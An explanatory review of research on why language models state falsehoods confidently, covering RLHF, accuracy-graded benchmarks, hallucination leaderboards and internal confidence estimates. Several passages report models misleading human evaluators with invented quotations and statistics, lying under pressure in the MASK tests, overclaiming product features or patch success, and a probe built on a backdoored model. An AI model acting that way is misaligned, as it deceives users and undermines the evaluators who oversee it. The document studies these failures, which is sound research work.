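After RLHF, people's approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, the readers' judgments after RLHF were less accurate than coin tosses. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so neither group had become lazier. Most evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people.

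Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than just more training, therefore probably caused the persuasion.

The models became better at arguing after RLHF. They made up evidence both before and after, but afterwards it was more believable. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Before RLHF, a model might switch from defending one answer to defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. Wrong programs also became harder to read after RLHF, and they often passed the evaluators' own tests.

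These results seem to conflict with the finding that raters don't favour emphatic wording. Wen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people were more likely to approve flawed answers when the answers were assertive or long. Perhaps an answer that sounds well supported impresses people more than a phrase like "I'm certain" does. If so, counting emphatic phrases would miss much of what raters reward.

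Wen and colleagues suggest that the programming model may have learned to predict the tests people would write. But programs that pass two simple tests will often pass other simple tests too, so rewarding programs that passed could have produced this result even if the model never learned to predict the tests.

The researchers also looked for signs of deception inside the models, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs in a model deliberately trained to write them when a certain trigger appeared. The researchers' probe did little better than guessing on the models trained with ordinary RLHF. This result is consistent with these models having no internal sign that their answers were wrong. But the earlier probe was built from a model's "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was a helpful AI, and a sign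 that a particular answer is mistaken might look quite different.

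## How grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Language models might have learned to answer questions they should decline even if no rater had ever preferred a confident answer. Many tests that developers use to compare models score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this scoring helps explain why models still *hallucinate*, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

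Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, give one explanation for why such falsehoods arise in pretraining and another for why later training does not remove them.

### False statements from error-free text

A model trained only on true statements will usually still produce some false ones. Kalai and colleagues show why mathematically, by comparing the task of writing a statement with that of judging whether a statement is valid.

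We can divide a large but finite set of plausible statements into valid ones and errors. The training text contains only valid ones. A test then draws half its items from the same source as the training text and half from the errors, picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. If there are *N* possible errors, we count the model as accepting any statement it gives a probability above 1/*N*.

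The model might also write any error that it accepts, with a probability above 1/*N*. The same error comes up in the test with a probability of only 1/(2*N*). Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's rate of false statements as to its rate of mistakes on the test. The model can also reject valid statements, but if it gives those too little probability, the remainder has to go to something else, which will often be an error. The result is:

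rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification − (valid statements ÷ errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability of the accepted statements under the model with their total probability in the source of the training text. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the ratio in the middle is only about 0.003. If a model misclassifies 10 per cent of the items and δ is 0.02, at least about 18 per cent of what it writes is false (0.2 − 0.003 − 0.02).

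The formula allows for models that never hallucinate. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a model that replies "I don't know" to everything. It makes no false statements, but its δ is close to 1 because hardly any real text looks like that. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since a model with a large δ could fit its training text better just by raising or lowering the probability of everything it accepts.

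### Facts that appear only once

A model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns it can learn from examples. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts like these, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

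This share estimates how much the model has never seen, not how much it forgets after seeing it only once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds on a birdwatcher's list belong to species she has seen only once, the next bird has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a new species. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training can't depend on a birthday the text doesn't contain, so one might as well draw that date at random after training. Even a program that memorised every birthday it saw and guessed the rest would be wrong almost 20 per cent of the time.

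Adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not solve this. In the theory, a well-calibrated model abstains on a question as often as the text does. But people who write about someone's birthday usually know it, so the model learns to answer such questions with a date.

The theory doesn't cover every kind of hallucination. Most published books and articles are mentioned many times, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

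This part of the account concerns missing knowledge, not a reward for sounding sure. It resembles a deficit explanation of anosognosia, except that the model lacks a fact about the world, whereas the patient lacks one about her own body. The model's probabilities may still indicate its ignorance. If it has never seen a certain birthday, it may give all 365 dates about the same probability, but the user sees only the date it picks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the first version of the study, describes asking a model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

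### What a wrong answer costs

Post-training could teach a model to abstain in such cases. Whether abstaining pays depends on the scoring. Take the scoring from the earlier treaty example, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, but let a wrong answer cost *L* points instead of 4. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L*

The expected score from answering is above zero when *p* × (1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so answering improves the score on average only if *p* is above the threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

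If wrong answers lose no points, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* again uses the birthday example. A model that guesses "September 10" for everybody is right about once in 365 tries, so over 3,650 questions it scores about ten points more than a model that always answers "I don't know", while making about 3,640 false statements.

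The table shows what happens to a model that has a 70 per cent chance of being right.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score for answering at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2 |

In the last row, the model gains on average 0.7 points per question from its right answers and loses 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 from its wrong ones, so answering lowers its score by 2 points per question.

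An examiner can create the same incentive without penalising wrong answers by giving *t* points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.9 points, a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average by abstaining.

This incentive exists even if nobody prefers confident answers. Grading by accuracy rewards answering over abstaining, but it does not necessarily reward hiding doubt. If the guess is right, a model that writes "September 10, but I'm only guessing" would earn the same point as one that gives only the date, provided the grader accepts the answer. The confident tone may come from other sources, such as the text the model learned to continue or raters who choose unhedged answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their division into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out phrases such as "I would guess".

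The argument gives something like a mixed account, in which a model guesses both because it lacks the fact and because wrong answers aren't penalized enough to favor abstaining.

### How popular tests score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that appeared on four influential leaderboards in June 2025. They found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. The others included multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option, competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software. SWE-bench gives the same score for a failed fix as for an admission of uncertainty. MMLU-Pro, one of the multiple-choice exams, has ten options per question, so a model with no relevant knowledge would score about 10% by guessing.

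The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. But the instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors. A grader that follows them could well score an invented answer higher than an honest "I don't know".

The survey covers only ten tests, and Kalai and colleagues point out that some less prominent tests give credit for abstaining. In a question from one of these, a Christian and a Muslim run from an explosion, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that one can't tell. One of the ten surveyed tests, Humanity's Last Exam, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. But a model could get every question wrong and still have a perfect calibration score if it stated 0 per cent confidence each time.

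A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the choice of score can matter. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
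| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

(OpenAI's earlier figures, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, differ somewhat but show the same pattern, with accuracy of 24 per cent for o4-mini and 22 per cent for the newer model.)

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on the plain questions, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.1 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

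The last row suggests that GPT-5-mini could, to some extent, identify the questions it was likely to get wrong and abstain from them. When prompted to guess, it answered about another 62 per cent of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43 per cent of the answers it gave without that prompt.

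### Stating the penalty in the question

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has used a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure, a threshold that doesn't suit every question. Getting an acronym wrong usually does little harm, whereas overstating how many people a lift can carry might kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring in the question itself. A model can then guess when wrong answers lose no points and decline to answer when they lose many, as students do in exams. They want to add such instructions to existing popular tests, because they doubt that a separate hallucination test would get enough attention.

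A case study tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This makes sense because a model guessing a birthday will often give a different date the second time.

The table shows average scores without and with this check, where 1 would mean a right answer to every question.

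| Model | Question only, no penalty | Prompt states no penalty | Prompt states a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

(The prompts expressed the penalty as the equivalent credit for abstaining.)

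On the plain questions, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it even though it prevented many false statements. With an open rubric, it improved every score. However, the middle column tests a slightly different check. When the prompt said there was no penalty, abstaining would have been pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Open rubrics therefore didn't by themselves reconcile abstaining with high accuracy.

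The check is also worthwhile when models aren't told the scoring rule. When Kalai and colleagues subtracted a point for each wrong answer without telling the models, the check still raised all four scores, for example from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5. Telling the models about the penalty helped mainly when the check wasn't used. In that case, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, which suggests that it could adjust its answers to the stakes to some extent.

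Kalai and colleagues also stated thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still far too little. Without the check, all four had negative scores at both penalties, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. Wang and colleagues found a more extreme failure to abstain, as described earlier.

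A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90 per cent of the answers a model chose to give were right. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. Overconfidence is one possible cause, but a model could also get a negative score if it has a sound internal estimate of its chance of being right and doesn't use it when deciding whether to answer.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty. Users rarely tell a model how sure it should be before it answers. A model could learn to be careful whenever a prompt mentions a penalty but keep guessing in ordinary conversation.

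### Hallucination and abstention rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, runs a factual test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test to measure both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. A model that always gives a full answer therefore has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent, even if it is nearly always right.

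On the original 6,000 questions, the best net score at launch in 2025 was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page later put GPT-6 Astra in the lead with 44. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Astra's hallucination rate was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. So if the newer model abstained on some questions the older one would have got right, it made up for those losses by answering others correctly.

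In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but a net score of 46.

We can work out roughly how often these two models abstained:

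- Gemini 4 Carbon must have answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and a little under 5 per cent wrongly. It left about 37 per cent unanswered or only partly answered.
- Claude Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22 per cent wrongly and left about 10 per cent. Its hallucination rate was therefore close to 70 per cent.

Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a mistake. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by about nine points. With a penalty of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by eight. With a penalty of 9, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 17 and Claude Fable 5.1 about −130.

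Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. Its net score was not among the three highest, so it can have answered no more than about 48 per cent of the questions correctly, and it must have left about half or more unanswered. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. On the older version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent.

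### Do test scores shape training?

The calculation shows that guessing earns more points on a test graded by accuracy, but not that this is why models guess. A model tested after its training ends doesn't learn from the score, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

A scoring rule could influence a model in two ways. Developers might use it as the reward in post-training, for instance by giving 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. The calculation would then apply directly, and training would favour attempting an answer over abstaining. Or developers might compare different versions of a model, or different training methods, and keep whichever does best on the popular tests. Kalai and colleagues say that developers do in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data and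 algorithms. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence. Their case study shows only what a developer who went by accuracy would choose.

Developers don't always seem to judge models by accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored slightly below o4-mini on the plain questions. Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of those questions unanswered, and when the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent. Anthropic could apparently have reported higher accuracy just by making the model guess more. In the published guidelines for its models, OpenAI also ranks a wrong answer below no answer.

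Hallucination rates also differ between companies that face the same public leaderboards. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku's was 28 per cent, while those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. The pressure to score well may still have pushed all three companies towards guessing, but something else, such as how each company trained its models, must explain the difference.

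Some of that pressure has since eased. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index that gives accuracy on the factual test a weight of 10 per cent and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 per cent. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the questions. If it abstains on the rest, it scores 10 points, 5 for accuracy and 5 for never hallucinating. If it guesses on the rest and is right a fifth of the time, its accuracy rises to 60 per cent, but its hallucination rate rises to 100 per cent, so it scores 6 points. Guessing no longer helps on this part of the index. Another part, HLE-Diamond, has a weight of 10 per cent and still gives credit only for correct answers.

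Such changes may not explain the lower hallucination rates of 2026, because the newer models also store more facts and their developers may have had other reasons to reduce false answers, including customer complaints. To find out whether the scoring rule itself makes a difference, researchers need to train copies of the same model with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

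## Whether models have self-knowledge that their answers do not show

A penalty for wrong answers should work best on a model that already has a good internal estimate, *q*, of the chance that each answer is right, because training then only has to make the model act on *q*. If *q* is poor or missing, training first has to improve or create it. Researchers can't observe *q* directly, but they can estimate it in several ways and sometimes try to change it.

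### Ways of estimating *q*

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. If a question has four numbered options and the model puts 85 per cent on "2", one can treat 85 per cent as its confidence. This works less well for free-form answers, because a model that is confident the capital of France is Paris may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

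One way to look for self-knowledge that a model's answers don't show is to ask the model to judge those answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and recorded the probability the models gave to "True". The models judged an answer better when they first saw several of their other attempts. The team also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there. Because the predictions required extra training, they don't show that the models had such an estimate beforehand.

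RLHF seemed to ruin the calibration of token probabilities, but *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that a simple adjustment largely repaired it on several tests. A model gives each option a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If one of two options leads by 4 points, it gets a probability of 98 per cent. The adjustment divides the scores by a number called the *temperature*. A temperature of 4 cuts the lead to 1 point and the probability to 73 per cent. Researchers use the same temperature for every question, so the adjustment adds no information about which answers are wrong. If it restores calibration, RLHF must have inflated the model's estimates without destroying the information in them.

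Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the most common answer comes up. This measure fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared agreement across ten attempts per question with the confidence that five chatbots stated. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.140 using agreement and 0.068 when it stated a probability with its answer. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.078 and 0.024. Stated confidence was sometimes worse, as with Claude 1 on science questions, and both measures were poor on questions that invite common misconceptions.

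The reported confidence *r* was often closer to *p*, the true chance of being right, than a standard measure of *q* was. This would be surprising if RLHF mainly taught models to hide their doubts. Tian and colleagues suggest that RLHF makes a model concentrate its probability on the answer people prefer. If so, agreement between its attempts would exaggerate how sure it is.

Researchers can use a probe, a small classifier like the one Wen and colleagues used to look for deception, to search a model's internal states for signs that an answer is wrong. But the probe may find information that the model never uses. Izawa and colleagues could use a classifier to determine how precisely models stored their numbers, although the models couldn't report this. To show that a model uses an internal signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour also changes.

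### Changing confidence inside a model

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to do this in a four-phase experiment. They rewrote SimpleQA, the factual test Kalai and colleagues also used, as multiple-choice questions and gave 1,000 of them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

In phase 1, the models had to pick one of four answers. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer, adjusted with a temperature they had set using 1,000 other questions. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were so extreme that they needed a temperature of 4.1. The researchers then showed each model its answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

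Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option, and GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of them. For every ten percentage points of extra confidence in phase 1, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. At 77 per cent confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text.

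However, abstaining did little to improve GPT-4o's accuracy. It answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly in phase 1. In phase 2 it answered 30.0 per cent correctly and 13.4 per cent incorrectly, so about 69 per cent of the answers it gave were right. It gave up about 34 right answers per 100 questions to avoid about 23 wrong ones. If its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60 per cent of the questions it declined, only slightly below its phase 1 rate. Yet on the calibration questions, a right answer had a 90 per cent chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one. If GPT-4o had consistently declined the questions it was least sure of, far more than 69 per cent of its remaining answers should have been right.

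The prompt may partly explain this result, because it included a false statement that some questions might have no correct option. A model might therefore have abstained because it thought all four answers were wrong, not because it doubted its own knowledge.

Phase 3 used only Gemma, because the researchers needed access to the model's internal states. They chose 25 questions where Gemma strongly favoured its answer over abstaining and 25 where it did so only slightly or not at all. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two sets differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers averaged Gemma's internal states for each set and calculated the difference between the two averages. As Gemma processed new questions, they added a small multiple of this difference to its internal states to make it more confident, or subtracted it to make it less confident.

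Without intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2 per cent of 500 questions. It abstained on 66.5 per cent under the strongest intervention to lower its confidence, and on 7.0 per cent under the strongest intervention to raise it. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the effect to confidence moving from the abstention option to the real answers, and another 26 per cent to a change in the level of confidence above which Gemma answered.

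This is strong evidence that the signal controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the signal may partly represent a preference for the fifth option. The 67 per cent figure has a similar problem, because Gemma picks whichever option has the highest probability, and moving probability away from abstention is almost the same as making it abstain less. A signal taken from phase 1, when Gemma couldn't abstain, would have allowed a cleaner test.

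In phase 4, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o's confidence in phase 1 and the stated threshold had about equally large effects on whether it abstained. But GPT-4o was too cautious, since at 80 per cent confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46 per cent. Gemma barely responded to the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best at a threshold of 100 per cent.

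The experiment also tested whether a model's internal states contain more information than its reports. Stated confidence and token probabilities correlated only loosely, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet each helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for the other. Stated confidence therefore carries information about what a model will do and isn't just a learned way of talking.

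A probe could partly predict both kinds of confidence from Gemma's internal states just before it answered, but it was much worse at predicting whether the answer was right. The probe scored a right answer above a wrong one 59 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Gemma's token probabilities. These internal states are an obvious place to look for accurate but hidden information about Gemma's mistakes, although a different probe might find more.

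### Statements that contradict beliefs

Researchers can look for a gap between *q* and *r* more directly by measuring what a model believes and what it asserts separately. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 prompts that pressure a model to say something false, for instance in a press statement. They also asked about the same fact three times in separate, neutral prompts. They counted a lie only when the neutral answers were consistent and the model contradicted them under pressure.

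Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. If a lack of knowledge caused these false statements, the models with more accurate beliefs should have made fewer of them.

Ren and colleagues show that a model under pressure can assert something it would otherwise deny, but they don't show that its ordinary overconfident answers arise the same way. The pressure comes from the prompt, so a model that lies may just be following instructions. They also built the intent to mislead into the scenarios instead of testing for it. And because they measured beliefs only without pressure, they can't show whether pressure changes them.

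Liang and colleagues changed the training instead of the prompt. RLHF made their shopping assistant far more likely to claim that a product had a feature when the product information listed it as missing. The absolute increase was larger when the product information didn't cover the feature.

| What Llama-3-8b said about a feature not mentioned in its information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
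| The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks it | 16.8% | 5.8% |

Before RLHF, the model usually said that it didn't know. Afterwards it rarely did, although it had the same information. Assertions increased most for claims that the model gave a low probability in a separate multiple-choice question. RLHF therefore seems to have changed what the model said much more than what it believed. The effect might be smaller in a model whose training also rewarded accuracy.

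### Predicting success at a task

The evidence is different when models predict whether they can do a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do.

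The researchers then offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, with a dollar for success and a dollar's penalty for failure. They chose each job so that the model had a 50 per cent chance of completing it. Accepting every job would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew its limits perfectly would average 50 cents per job offered. The models had the results of their earlier jobs, but even after repeated failures, they all continued to predict success more than half the time. Similarly, some stroke patients admit that an arm has just failed to move but still believe that it works.

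GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the jobs and made a profit, although it got no better at telling which ones it could do.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated. This suggests that the models were using those estimates, and that the error lay between *p* and *q*. Sonnet 3.5 may be an exception, because it began to decline many more jobs while its stated confidence fell only slightly. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, but a model would behave the same way if its internal estimate had fallen further than the confidence it reported.

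Some models may have no useful estimate of their chance of success before they start a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which completed about a fifth of its simulated household tasks. In a check on 64 tasks, the model put its chance of success at exactly 50 per cent at the first step of every task. Its estimates seemed much better when the researchers combined all the steps, but failed and successful attempts tend to differ in length, so counting the steps could predict the outcome as well as the model did, without any self-knowledge.

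### Agents judging finished work

A coding agent often has to decide whether its work is done. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software problems. Another copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, then estimated the chance that the proposed fix was correct.

The last column below gives the chance that a patch that worked received a higher estimate than one that failed.

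| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate three-quarters of the way through | Average estimate for the finished patch | Separation of good from bad patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% | 0.55 |

The final estimates were far too high and barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Claude's average estimate was 17 per cent when it assessed unfinished work but 61 per cent when it assessed the finished patch. Its earlier drops in confidence were, if anything, misleading, because they averaged 46 points for patches that worked and 38 points for those that failed. A stable internal estimate that the model merely withheld would not explain the jump at the end. The estimates seem to depend heavily on what the model is assessing at the time.

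In one case, a patch was meant to make a new field appear in search results. The reviewing model judged it plausible and gave it an 85 per cent chance of working. When the researchers told the model to look for bugs instead, it found that other code would still leave the field out, and gave the patch a 25 per cent chance. The patch failed. The model could have found the bug the first time, but it hadn't looked for it. This is more like the weak drive to check that Vuilleumier proposed for anosognosic patients than like hidden knowledge.

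Looking for bugs didn't always help in this way. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for those that failed, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger on failed patches, but with 100 problems the difference could have been due to chance.

A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about their own patches and about another model's.

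Models may still have some ability to introspect. Kaddour and colleagues cite Lindsey (2026), who found that models have a limited but functional awareness of their internal states. This awareness would help a coding agent only if one of those states contained a good estimate of whether the patch works.

### Where the estimate fails and where the report does

For programming tasks, most of the gap probably lies between *p* and *q*. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for finished patches were 38 points too high on average, and asking a different question lowered the estimates without making them more informative. The models in the job experiment also acted on their stated confidence, which is hard to explain if their internal estimates were much lower. Neither study examined internal states, so the models might still contain a better estimate that they don't use. Gemini is particularly hard to judge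 because it put its chance of success at 99 per cent on average before starting work, and such uniform reports could hide a wide range of internal estimates.

The shopping assistant is the best example of a gap between *q* and *r*. MASK shows that a prompt can create a similar gap without further training.

Factual questions fall somewhere in between. Gemma's internal states contained little information about which of its answers were wrong, so even a candid report would have been of limited use. GPT-4o had a much better estimate of whether its answers were correct but used it poorly when deciding whether to abstain, which is a failure of decision-making rather than of estimation or honest reporting. A stated penalty for wrong answers might correct this, but it would do little for a coding agent that sincerely expects its patch to work.

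## Whether models respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers

A stated penalty can also help to show what is wrong with a model. Suppose a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right but tends to answer anyway, because training rewarded answering. If a prompt says that mistakes lose points, this model should abstain more as the penalty rises, mostly on questions it would have got wrong. A model that can't judge its own answers has no basis for choosing when to abstain, so its abstention rate should stay flat, or it should abstain on questions it would have got right.

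Suppose a model would get 45 of 50 easy questions and 15 of 50 hard ones right, with one point for each right answer. With no penalty, it should answer them all and score 60. With a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, answering them all would score 60 − 160 = −100. A model that can tell easy questions from hard ones would decline the hard ones and score 45 − 20 = 25. If it declined half the questions at random, it would score about −50.

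The second prediction, that the abstention rate stays flat, holds only if the model also overestimates its accuracy. A model that can't tell which questions it will get right may still know that it gets about 60 per cent of them right. With a penalty of 4, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80 per cent, so this model should decline every question. Researchers therefore have to look at both how many questions a model declines and which ones.

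Ramachandran studied a similar question in patients by offering them a choice between prizes, but he tested only one level of stakes. Researchers can ask a model the same questions again with stakes a thousand times higher.

### Penalties of up to 100 points

Wang and colleagues gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, a test they call RiskEval. A right answer earned 1 point, replying "ABSTAIN" earned 0, and a wrong answer carried a penalty that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The prompt stated these scoring rules and asked for a confidence rating. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a graduate-level science test called GPQA Diamond, and a set of school maths problems.

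With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent confident, but the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is correct, because a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer as an abstention if the model's stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score from −0.688 to −0.004. (They divide each score by 1 plus the penalty, so a wrong answer never loses more than 1 point.) They conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but fail to act on it.

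The improvement is weak evidence for that. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was about 51 per cent, far below the 91 per cent or more that the rule required, so the rule must have discarded nearly all of its answers. Always abstaining would have scored 0, and all ten models stayed below 0 on this exam even with the rule applied to their stated confidence.

That confidence was also badly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, where the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 points. GPT-4.1-mini gave an average confidence of 91 per cent and can only have been right about 7 per cent of the time. It is hard to say that such a model "knows" how uncertain it is. Most of the models were much better calibrated on GPQA Diamond, and nine of the ten scored above 0 on it with the rule. But those scores are averages that include low penalties, where a model can get a positive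 score by answering every question, so they don't establish that the confidence ratings picked out the right questions to answer.

The models also failed in different ways despite their similar abstention rates. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next gave an average confidence of 94 per cent, which is above the threshold for a penalty of 10. At penalties of 10 or more, about half of its decisions were correct given its stated confidence, and in the other half its confidence missed the threshold by only about 5 points on average. Its main fault was greatly overestimating its chance of being right, and with estimates that high, even a model trying to avoid penalties would often have answered. GPT-5-nano apparently stated serious doubt and answered anyway. Only 19 per cent of its decisions matched its stated confidence, and in the rest its confidence missed the threshold by about 45 points.

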